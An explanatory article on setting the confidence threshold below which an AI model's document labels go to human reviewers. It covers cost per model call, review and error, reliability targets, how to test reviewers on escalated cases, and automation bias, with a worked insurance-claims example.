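# Choosing the cheapest escalation threshold that meets a reliability target

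## What an escalation threshold does

An escalation threshold is the confidence level below which an organisation sends a case to a person instead of accepting an AI model's answer. It suits work in which a model decides a large stream of similar cases and people can settle the doubtful ones at a cost. Raising the threshold takes more of the reviewers' time but lets fewer errors through.

Sorting insurance documents is work of this kind. Fullerton Health, which handles tens of millions of health claims a year in nine markets, has built a system that reads the documents claimants upload from their phones. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026) describes how the system assigns each file to one of more than twenty types, such as claim form, invoice, receipt or discharge summary. The type determines which fields the software extracts next.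 It also shows whether a claim is complete, since some insurers want at least a claim form and an invoice or receipt. The system got the type right for 93 percent of documents in Singapore and 97 percent in Vietnam. Claimants deal with the remaining errors themselves by reviewing and correcting the form the app fills in.

Suppose instead that an insurer with a similar model employs clerks to do the checking, and wants them to look only at documents for which the model's confidence is low.

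### One document, then all of them

A model labels a photographed page as an invoice. The insurer pays a small model cost (c_m) whether or not a clerk reviews the page. The label comes with a confidence (p), the estimated probability that it is right, which in this example is 0.83. The software compares p with the escalation threshold (t). If t is 0.80, the page becomes an automated case, meaning that the insurer accepts the model's label without review. If t is 0.90, the software escalates the page to a clerk, who decides its type, and the insurer also pays the review cost (c_h).

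Research papers call escalation deferring, rejecting or abstaining. Some set the threshold on the probability of error, 1 − p, so a limit of 0.10 in those papers is a threshold of 0.90 here.

The comparison depends on how accurate the confidence score is. Calibration adjusts the score so that, of the cases scored 0.9, about 90 percent are right. The insurer needs a labelled sample, a set of documents whose true type it already knows, both to calibrate the score and to set the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, as when a bill and a receipt look alike, from novelty, when a document resembles nothing in the training data. Even with a well-calibrated score, a threshold on the model's own confidence handles ambiguity better than novelty, because the score for a novel document isn't based on comparable examples.

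Over a month the single outcomes add up to a few totals. Base accuracy (a) is the share of all documents the model would get right with no review at all. The escalated share (e) is the fraction that reaches a clerk, and it grows as t rises. Clerks make mistakes too, so reviewer accuracy (h) is the share of escalated documents they get right. System accuracy is the share of all documents, automated and escalated together, that end with the right type:

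system accuracy = (1 − e) × (accuracy on automated cases) + e × h

The lowest system accuracy the insurer is willing to accept is its reliability target (R).

### The problem, and why both extremes are poor

The insurer wants to spend as little per document as it can while still meeting its target. It pays for the model on every document and for a clerk on the share e, so the problem in one line is:

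minimise c_m + e·c_h, subject to system accuracy ≥ R

With a single model, c_m is fixed, so the task is to find the smallest escalated share that meets the target. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in enterprises, compares oversight policies in much the same way, by the least human review each needs to reach a given reliability. One comparison was between a plain confidence threshold and a policy that also sent a person every case the model had labelled indeterminate, regardless of its confidence. The added rule required more review on 10 of 16 systems at a target of 0.80, but on only 6 of 15 at 0.85, so it did not reliably reduce review.

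Model cost varies only when there is more than one model. A cascade runs models in order from cheapest to most expensive, and each passes on the cases where its confidence is low. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) places a human expert after a small and a large language model. It minimises a weighted sum of errors, computing cost and referrals to the expert, whereas the insurer here requires a fixed minimum accuracy.

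A threshold of zero turns review off. This is the cheapest setting, and it is enough if base accuracy already meets the target. Otherwise, the insurer misses the target. Escalating everything costs c_m + c_h per document, and most of the reviews change nothing. If the model is right 93 times in 100, a clerk looks at 93 correct labels for every 7 that need correcting. Some reviews do harm, since clerks sometimes overrule a right answer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that escalating a group of cases raises accuracy exactly when the reviewers are more accurate than the model on that group. They tested this on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Their formula put the break-even reviewer accuracy at about 93 percent, and in simulations it fell between 90 and 95 percent.

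Organisations can end up reviewing nearly every case without intending to. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and escalates any image with a confidence score below 0.90, a threshold its designers did not optimise. On a test set of 270 images, 237 went to review, and those reviews caught two errors. Both errors were among the 14 images scored below 0.60. The model had classified the other 223 escalated images correctly, with an average confidence of about 80 percent, so its scores badly understated its accuracy on them. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors with 14 reviews, although two errors are far too few to choose a threshold by.

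Whether a threshold like 0.90 or 0.99 is strict or lenient therefore depends on the scores a particular model gives. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) shows this within one deployed system. Staff look at every draft, and a threshold of 0.99, applied to the lowest-confidence field on each page, helps decide which pages get a full review. The threshold passed 2,702 pages, of which 19 were wrong, and held back 97.2 percent of all wrong pages. For reading owners' details, though, only 0.6 percent of pages reached 0.99, and nearly every record went to full review.

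### Where the idea comes from

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived an early version of the rule in 1957 for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow treated reading as a statistical decision in which the machine could also reject a character. In 1970, by then at IBM, he gave the rule its simple form: the machine accepts the most likely reading if its probability is high enough, and otherwise sets the character aside for "rescan or manual inspection".

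Chow called a rule optimal if no other rule rejects fewer characters at the same error rate. The insurer has the same problem if the people who inspect the rejects never err. Chow also showed that removing each further error takes more rejections as the error rate falls. The machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly, so one more rejection at confidence p removes, on average, only 1 − p of an error. Removing one error therefore takes two and a half extra reviews around a threshold of 0.60 and twenty around 0.95.

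How far to go along that curve depends on what an error costs, and Chow's 1970 paper expresses the threshold as a ratio of costs. Write L for the cost of an error, the money lost on average when a case ends with a wrong answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) extends the rule to reviewers who sometimes err. In the present symbols, a review is worth its price whenever

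p < h − c_h / L

If a review costs $2, reviewers are right 98 percent of the time, and an error costs $20, the threshold is 0.98 − 2/20, or 0.88. The cost of an error differs between fields such as a claim amount and a visit date, so no single threshold is right for every field on a form.

Many organisations cannot put a figure on L. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to put a figure on handing control back to the driver or on failing to do so. The alternative is to set an acceptable error rate and automate as many cases as it permits. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the name selective classification for prediction with a reject option. They described it as a trade-off between risk, the error rate on automated cases, and coverage,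 the share of cases automated (1 − e). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes both formulations, one that assigns costs to errors and rejections and one that maximises coverage while keeping risk within a target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv added a practical procedure for deep neural networks. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the procedure searches a labelled sample for a confidence threshold that will keep errors within that limit with high probability. They tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right on about 93.5 percent of images when it answered for all of them. With a 1 percent limit, the network answered for 79 percent of the test images and was wrong on 0.92 percent of those.

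Any threshold chosen to meet a reliability target would also be optimal without the target if errors had a certain cost. That cost is the implied price of an error, which economists call the shadow price of the target. An insurer that pays $2 per review, as above, and settles on a threshold of 0.88 to satisfy a regulator is acting as if each error cost $20. If its managers know that an error costs them $3, they have a reason to ask what purpose the stricter standard serves.

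Selective classification doesn't consider who takes a rejected case or how well they handle it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) account for this in *Predict Responsibly*, using an approach they call learning to defer. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. Ordinary rejection would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They proved that ordinary rejection is a special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

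Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated that when only accuracy counts, the best rule is to defer where the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also gave a training objective for this rule that works with any number of classes. The objective is consistent, which means that minimising it leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Training the model and the deferral rule together can also fit the model to the cases its expert finds hard, which adding a threshold afterwards cannot do.

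Those gains exist in principle but are less certain in practice. On the Columbia River task, Yu and colleagues found that Chow's confidence rule cost 0.416 units a day, where one unit is the price of a review. Two learning-to-defer methods, adapted to an already trained model, cost 1.048 and 1.310. This comparison covers only one task with illustrative error costs, and the adaptation gives up the joint training that Mozannar and Sontag recommend. Still, the result makes a single threshold on well-calibrated confidence a sensible starting point.

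### A worked example

Give the insurer round numbers:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | a | 90 percent |
| Share of documents with confidence below t | e | t^9 |
| Reviewer accuracy, on any document | h | 98 percent |
| Model cost per document | c_m | $0.02 |
| Review cost | c_h | $2 |
| Reliability target | R | 95 percent |

The second row gives the distribution of the model's confidence scores. A threshold of t would escalate a share t^9 of the documents, which is 0.2 percent at 0.5, 13 percent at 0.8 and 39 percent at 0.9. Most scores are therefore high, and only a few documents have low ones. The density at confidence p is 9p^8, so about 4 percent of documents score between 0.90 and 0.91.

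Confidence in the example is calibrated, so its average, 0.9, must equal the base accuracy. The example uses this curve because sums over powers of t can be done by hand, and a real model's scores will follow a less convenient one. The curve is still plausible, since it belongs to the Beta family. Murić and Minton (2026) use that family to simulate classifier scores in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, after finding that the scores of their own record-matching system cluster near the extremes. They assume perfect reviewers, whereas the clerks here get one document in fifty wrong. As the melanoma case suggests, the example's most generous assumption is that the clerks do equally well on easy and hard documents.

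The insurer pays $0.02 a document with no review and gets 90 percent right, five points short of its target. Full review raises the cost to $2.02 a document and accuracy to 98 percent, three points above the target. The cheapest threshold that meets the target is a little above 0.85.

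## Pricing a model call, a review and an error

The worked example assumes that a model call costs $0.02 and a review costs $2. With a single model and a fixed target, neither figure affects the threshold, because the target concerns only accuracy. The two figures determine the total cost, which model is worth buying and the implied price of an error. An organisation that uses Chow's rule to set its threshold from the cost of an error also needs the review cost.

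### Model cost

AI laboratories charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose that a photographed page, with the instructions and the descriptions of the document types, comes to 5,000 input tokens, and the model's answer to 500 output tokens. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for managers, quotes prices from early July 2026: about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a rate that OpenAI's *API Pricing* confirms. At that rate one document costs

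5,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 500 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $0.025 + $0.015 = $0.04

An earlier light model, at $0.20 and $1.25 per million, would have done the same work for $0.0016.

Newer models have since replaced these. The next table repeats the calculation with late November 2026 rates from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The rate for GPT-6 Luna is from OpenAI's September listing.

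| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December) | $4 | $20 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.015 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00075 |

The most expensive models cost 80 times as much as the cheapest. These rates don't last long. Fable 5.2 replaced a version priced at $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price on 1 December when a promotion ended. All three companies also charge about 10 percent more for processing within a chosen region, which an insurer handling health records may need.

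Discounts can matter more than the choice between neighbouring rows. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait for batch processing, and it charges much less for repeated input that its servers have cached. If 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens are the same instructions every time, caching cuts the cost of Sonnet 5.5 from $0.015 to $0.0074 a document, and batch processing halves that again. The first call after the cache expires costs more than usual, though. UT Austin's *Optimize cost per accepted result*, a set of course slides, advises checking the usage records, since turning caching on doesn't guarantee a discount.

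Reasoning tokens, by contrast, raise the cost of a call. Many models work through a problem in text that the user may never see, and Google Cloud bills that text at the same rate as the answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that such tokens made up a median 94.7 percent of inference cost in benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. It calls the expense inefficient for tasks that need only routing, formatting or a short answer, and sorting documents is a similar task. A little reasoning is still affordable. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 500 reasoning tokens raise the cost of a document from $0.015 to $0.02, the figure in the worked example. Using 5,000 would raise it to $0.065, more than GPT-6.2 Astra costs without reasoning.

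List prices are therefore a poor guide to which model is cheaper in use. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that ranking models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons. In Moon's own measurements, Claude Fable 5 answered 30 problems from a mathematics competition at a mean cost of $0.216 and a median of $0.105, and one call cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. The mean is the right figure for c_m because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total bill. A pilot of ten documents can easily miss the rare, expensive calls that raise the mean.

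Retries raise the cost of a model call slightly. Google Cloud generally doesn't charge for failed requests, but it does charge for unusable answers. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, which gives the expected cost of one success if attempts are independent. If 5 percent of the insurer's calls return no valid label, the cost rises from $0.02 to $0.021. The paper defines success as a correct answer, but the insurer can apply the formula only to failures its software can detect, which don't include plausible wrong labels.

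Some confidence scores require extra model calls. If the software asks the model the same question five times and measures how often the answers agree, c_m rises from $0.02 to $0.10. At $2 a review, the better score pays for itself only if it cuts the escalated share by at least four percentage points at the same system accuracy.

### Review cost

A review costs the reviewer's time multiplied by the loaded wage, which is what an hour of work costs the employer, including benefits, payroll taxes and equipment. A four-minute review at $30 an hour costs $2.

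That covers one clerk looking at one document without interruption. A supervisor who costs $45 an hour and oversees fifteen clerks would add $3 to each clerk's hour, bringing the review to $2.20. If one document in ten also goes to a second clerk, the average rises to $2.42. If clerks also spend only 80 percent of their paid hours reviewing, because documents arrive unevenly, it rises to $3.03. The worked example keeps $2 as the full price including these additions, which leaves a clerk a little over two and a half minutes per document.

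An American employer can start with the median pay that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for a reviewer's occupation. Review times are harder to find. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, estimates that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work, at a cost of $86. That figure is based on median wages of about $47 an hour and excludes benefits and the time needed to repair rejected work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the 109 minutes with the 404 an expert needs to do the whole task. Review alone therefore takes 27 percent of the time the model is meant to save. Those tasks take far longer than reading an invoice, so an insurer has to time its own clerks.

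The insurer also has to time clerks on the kind of documents it will escalate. Suppose clerks need three minutes for 77 percent of documents and seven minutes for the other 23 percent. A trial on a random sample would give an average of 3.92 minutes, or $1.96 per document. If the slow documents are also the ones the model is unsure about, the insurer will escalate mostly those and pay $3.50 for each.

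Lijo offers a reason to expect this. In his model of checking, a reviewer keeps looking for an error until the chance of finding one no longer justifies another minute. If an existing error takes κ minutes to find on average, the best checking time rises by κ × ln(q₂/q₁) when the error rate goes from q₁ to q₂. In the worked example, 10 percent of all labels are wrong, compared with about 23 percent of those with confidence below 0.85. With a κ of one minute, a careful reviewer would spend about 50 seconds longer on an escalated document than on a random one.

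There is little evidence for that formula. Lijo tested it on an AI reviewer, not on people, that checked financial figures against company filings. The reviewer checked more when he gave it a higher error rate, but it nearly always looked up either nothing or all nine lines, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. Some escalated documents may also be quick to deal with, such as a blurred photograph that the clerk only has to ask the sender to replace. The average review time also changes with the threshold, because a higher threshold sends clearer documents to the clerks. It is safest to time clerks on documents from each confidence band that the insurer might escalate.

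A short review time can also mean that nobody checked. The AI reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews when Lijo told it that 3 percent of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30 percent. Wrong figures remained in 22.5 percent of the finished briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. Clerks who trust the model too much may do the same, so the insurer should measure review time and reviewer accuracy on the same reviews.

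Lijo's break-even formula divides the saving per review by the rise in the error rate to find the error cost above which faster reviewing loses money. Suppose clerks cut their time per review from four minutes to three, which saves $0.50, and their accuracy falls from 98 to 96 percent. The change saves money only if an error costs less than $0.50 / 0.02, or $25. Lijo applied the same formula to a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. One group saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

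### Running costs and fixed costs

McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable cost of running a bank's customer service AI agent, and tokens for 20 to 25 percent. For customer onboarding, it expects specialists to review 10 to 20 percent of the agent's runs. McKinsey's article does not include the data behind these estimates.

If both sets of figures applied to one workflow, oversight would cost about three times as much as tokens, and a single review would cost 15 to 30 times as much as the tokens for one run. In the worked example, a review costs 100 times as much. Clerks review about 23 percent of documents at the threshold that meets the target, so reviews make up $0.47 of the $0.49 running cost per document. An agent that makes many model calls per case would come closer to McKinsey's split. The insurer would gain little from a cheaper model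 of the same quality, since halving the price of a call saves one cent per document, while escalating one fewer document in every hundred saves two.

Only costs that change with the number of calls or reviews belong in c_m and c_h. McKinsey treats cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain an agent as fixed costs. The labelled sample is also a fixed cost if the insurer pays for it once. Fixed costs are the same at every threshold, so they don't affect which threshold is cheapest, although they may affect whether automation is worthwhile.

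Dividing a total budget by the number of cases mixes fixed costs with per-case costs. In an example from McKinsey, a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year to onboard 2,500 customers and $15,000 to $20,000 to onboard 5,000. The average at the lower volume is $4 to $6 per customer. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and so do the high ends, the additional 2,500 customers cost $5,000, or $2 each. At that rate, the first 2,500 also account for $5,000, and the remaining $5,000 to $10,000 at the lower volume is fixed.

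Salaries can be a fixed or a variable cost. When clerks on a fixed shift have time to spare, one more review costs the insurer nothing, but over a year, a higher threshold means employing more clerks. The full cost of a review, including salaries, is therefore the right one to use for a threshold that will stay in place for months.

### The cost of an error

No invoice shows what an error costs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define its price as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one error, and they work out an estimate for medical diagnosis from malpractice suits:

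L = mean payout × probability that an error leads to a suit

They take $500,000 as the payout, rounded up from a published mean of $485,348. To get the probability they use Bayes' theorem, which derives it from three quantities that are easier to find. Two thirds of suits involve a genuine error. A doctor has a 7.4 percent chance of facing a claim in any year, or one claim every 13.5 years, and at three diagnoses an hour makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time. Zellinger and Thomson put the share of diagnoses that are wrong at 1 in 100. The probability is then

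(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500

and the cost of an error is $500,000 / 1,500, or about $333. They introduce the estimate as "about $1,000", but their own inputs give the lower figure.

Changing one input at a time shows how loose the result is:

| Change | Cost of an error |
|---|---|
| None | $333 |
| One diagnosis an hour instead of three | $1,000 |
| 1 diagnosis in 20 wrong | $67 |
| 1 diagnosis in 1,000 wrong | $3,333 |
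| Only one claim in four leads to a payout | $83 |

The share of wrong diagnoses is the weakest input. Zellinger and Thomson infer it from an estimate that 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year, with a rough allowance for people who receive several diagnoses. A higher share lowers the cost per error, because the same number of suits is spread over more errors. The last row matters if the published mean covers only suits that ended in a payment.

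A larger omission is the harm to patients. The $333 covers what a hospital or its insurer might pay in court, and most misdiagnosed patients never sue. A hospital that used this figure to decide how much review to buy would ignore most of the harm its errors do.

The insurer can adapt the method by tracing what happened after a sample of wrong labels. Suppose that staff further down the line put 80 percent of them right at a cost of $5 each. Another 16 percent lead to a phone call and a new upload, at $25. In the remaining 4 percent the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, for instance because the model took a quotation for a receipt, and loses $300. The cost of an error is then

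0.80 × $5 + 0.16 × $25 + 0.04 × $300 = $20

Wrong payments are the rarest outcome and the hardest to measure, but they account for $12 of the $20 cost of an error. Finding four among 100 traced errors is consistent with a true rate between about 1 and 10 percent. An error costs about $14 if the rate is 2 percent and staff catch the other two of those four, and about $32 if the rate is 8 percent.

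Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices when the true price is uncertain, since the best choice of model often stays the same. The threshold is more sensitive to price. With $2 reviews and clerks who are right 98 percent of the time, increasing the price of an error from $14 to $32 raises the threshold from 0.84 to 0.92 and more than doubles the number of documents the clerks must read.

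## Setting the target, measuring the reviewers and checking the target can be reached

An insurer that is unsure what an error costs can set a reliability target instead, such as 95 percent, but it must also decide which cases count towards that target.

### Which cases count

In the worked example the target applies to system accuracy, so it covers every document. The error limit in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure covers automated cases only. With the example's confidence scores, the model correctly labels a share 0.9 × (1 − t^10) of all documents without review, so

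accuracy on automated cases = 0.9 × (1 − t^10) / (1 − t^9)

One threshold can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, or the reverse:

| Threshold | Escalated share | Accuracy on automated cases | System accuracy, clerks 98% right | System accuracy, clerks 93% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.851 | 23% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 0.88 | 32% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The system as a whole is more accurate than the model is on unchecked documents whenever the clerks do better on the documents they review than the model does on the rest. At a threshold of 0.851, the system reaches 95 percent accuracy with good clerks, although the model is right on only 94.1 percent of the unchecked documents. At 0.88, the model reaches 95 percent on the unchecked documents, but the system falls short of 95 percent with the weaker clerks.

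A target on all cases suits an insurer that wants to limit the total number of wrong labels. A target on automated cases protects claimants whose documents no one reads, and the insurer can check it without knowing how accurate its clerks are. In this example it also costs more, because moving from 0.851 to 0.88 raises the running cost from $0.49 to $0.65 a document.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports the same difference in a Dutch study of breast screening. The researchers chose thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested the result on the other half. The model alone decided the 38 percent of examinations where its prediction was classed as certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The whole system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 6.7 when two radiologists read everything. On the examinations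 the model decided alone, it found 85.4 percent of cancers and the radiologists found 88.9 percent. The gap is about three cancers and could easily be chance, but a screening programme with a strict target for automated examinations might have rejected a rule that did well overall.

A system's unaided accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need to meet a target set over all cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems from the READY study whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent overall, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent.

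### Where the figure comes from

Some targets come from a contract or a service goal. OpenAI's *Model selection*, a guide for developers, gives the example of triaging 90 percent of customer service calls correctly at the first interaction. A contract should state who decides which answers are correct, or the two sides will measure different things.

Laws tend to state requirements without a tolerated error rate. California's civil code, for instance, lists what a debt buyer must show before a court orders a defendant who hasn't responded to pay. Taken literally, the code sets a target of 100 percent, which no threshold can reach while both the model and the reviewers make mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. They found that 4 percent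 had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have been for a smaller sum and 32 percent needed amended paperwork.

Another common way to set the target is to use the performance of the old process. The Dutch researchers compared their rule with double reading. Similarly, *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* tested whether a mixed procedure for liver cancer missed no more lesions than the existing one. The best of four simulated procedures met that condition and cut the radiologists' workload by 54.5 percent. A target of this kind depends on measuring the old process accurately. Before the audit, the Los Angeles court could have taken its own decisions as the standard and copied their errors.

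An organisation can also work out the accuracy at which automation pays for itself. OpenAI does this for a classifier that looks for fake news. A right answer saves the $50 that a human review would have cost, and a wrong one leads to complaints and further review costing $300. If a is the model's accuracy, gains and losses balance when

50 × a = 300 × (1 − a), so a = 300 / 350 = 85.7 percent

OpenAI gives a break-even accuracy of 85.8 percent and suggests aiming for 90 percent or more. Its calculation treats the $300 cost of a wrong answer as a net loss. If a wrong answer also saves the $50 cost of a review, the break-even accuracy falls to 83.3 percent. The calculation also assumes that human reviewers would have made no mistakes.

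The more serious limitation is that the calculation compares full automation with full review. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time gains 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $300, or $15 an article, but it loses money on average on articles where its chance of being right is below 85.7 percent. If its confidence scores follow the curve in the worked example and people review the quarter of articles that score below 0.857, the average gain rises to about $22.50. The break-even figure therefore works better as an escalation threshold than as a target for average accuracy.

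OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* has a second example, from a customer service desk. Each case the AI solves saves $20. Most failures cost $40 because a person has to take over the case, but in 5 percent of failures the customer leaves for good, which costs $1,000. An average failure then costs $88, and the break-even accuracy is 88/108, or 81.5 percent. If 10 percent of failures drove the customer away, the break-even accuracy would be 87 percent.

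### Testing reviewers on the right cases

Whether a target can be reached depends on h, the reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases. Testing reviewers on ordinary cases can badly overstate h. Suppose clerks label 98 percent of a random sample correctly but only 93 percent of the documents with confidence below 0.85. Both figures can be true if the clerks get 99.5 percent of the easier documents right. A threshold of 0.85 would then give a system accuracy of 93.8 percent instead of the 95 percent calculated from the random-sample figure.

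The insurer should therefore test its clerks, as it times them, on documents from the confidence bands it might escalate. These can differ from a random sample. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a small check in which two experts reviewed details that a language model had extracted from clinical trial protocols. They agreed with the model on all 24 randomly chosen items, but on only 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence. The experts were judging the model's own output, so these are rates of agreement and may overstate how often it was right.

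The reference answers have to come from people who haven't seen the model's label or the clerk's. For the Los Angeles audit, Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students assess each case separately and took the majority view. The students averaged 14 minutes a case, compared with about four for the court's attorneys. Even then, two students agreed on only 88 percent of cases for the hardest requirement, which is why the researchers added a third. Errors in the reference answers matter most when reviewers are good. If the clerks and the reference answers are each right 98 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the clerks will appear to be right only about 96 percent of the time.

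A test of 200 low-confidence documents gives a usable first estimate of the clerks' accuracy. If they get four wrong, their true accuracy probably lies between 95 and 99.5 percent. They should work with their usual screen, time limit and mix of documents, ideally without knowing which ones belong to the test. Simulations can't replace this test. Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who were equally accurate on every case, but experiments with people suggest that real reviewers' accuracy varies from case to case.

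### Cases that people also find hard

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested several models on 100 items that people had labelled. Five models had error rates of 4 to 10 percent on the 79 items people found clear, and 24 to 48 percent on the 21 items people were unsure about. Some of the apparent errors on those 21 may be mistakes in the human labels, since the labellers themselves were unsure.

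How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted errors. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell, and 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. An insurance clerk may likewise notice a misread date more easily than a quotation laid out like a receipt.

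People and models don't always find the same cases difficult. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, the AI did at least as well on ambiguous mammograms as on the whole set. Its area under the curve, roughly the chance of ranking a woman who should be recalled above one who should not, was 88 percent for the ambiguous images and 86 percent overall. People and models work better together when they find different cases difficult, because each can help with cases the other finds hard.

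### The pull of the model's answer

Reviewers who see the model's answer may accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Because the system was simulated and the researchers had arranged its early success, these figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for daily work.

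Other experiments found much less harm. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students up to ten minutes for each of 12 debt cases and randomly chose which students would see an AI's recommendations. The students who saw them were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 percent faster. They followed some wrong advice but caught most of it, perhaps because each recommendation came with quotations from the case file that they could check. On six of the seven legal requirements, the students with the AI were more accurate than both the unaided students and the AI alone.

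In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, junior doctors who saw AI advice corrected 4.1 percent of their diagnoses and changed another 1.5 percent from right to wrong. Reviewers sometimes don't follow good advice. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. They found 50 percent of cases on their own, while the AI found 82 percent. After seeing the AI's answers, they found only 48 percent, although they raised far fewer false alarms.

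The choice of participants may explain part of this variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts worked on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

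Favourable results on a random set of cases may not carry over to escalated ones. The legal assistant was right 87 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the requirement, so following it usually gave the right answer. The insurer's model is right on only about 77 percent of documents with confidence below 0.85. If clerks accept its label on one escalated document in five, whether or not it is right, a fifth of the benefit of review disappears. The threshold that should have raised system accuracy from 90 to 95 percent would then raise it only to 94.

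One remedy is to hide the model's label until the clerk has chosen one. In the mammography study, showing radiologists the AI's interpretation raised their area under the curve only from 83 to 84 percent, while combining their independent readings with the AI's raised it to 88 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends asking reviewers to explain both agreements and disagreements with the model, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Requiring extra work only for disagreements is a mistake. People rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through when Beck and colleagues required them to type in the right value after each rejection. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

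### Workload and rare errors

Time pressure probably lowers reviewer accuracy, but the evidence from Los Angeles doesn't separate it from other causes. The court rejected none of 92 requests for judgment, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. In the experiment, law students without AI help rejected requests with such defects 73 percent of the time. The students had up to ten minutes, but they also had a checklist and recent training, and they knew they were in a study.

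People also tend to miss rare items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

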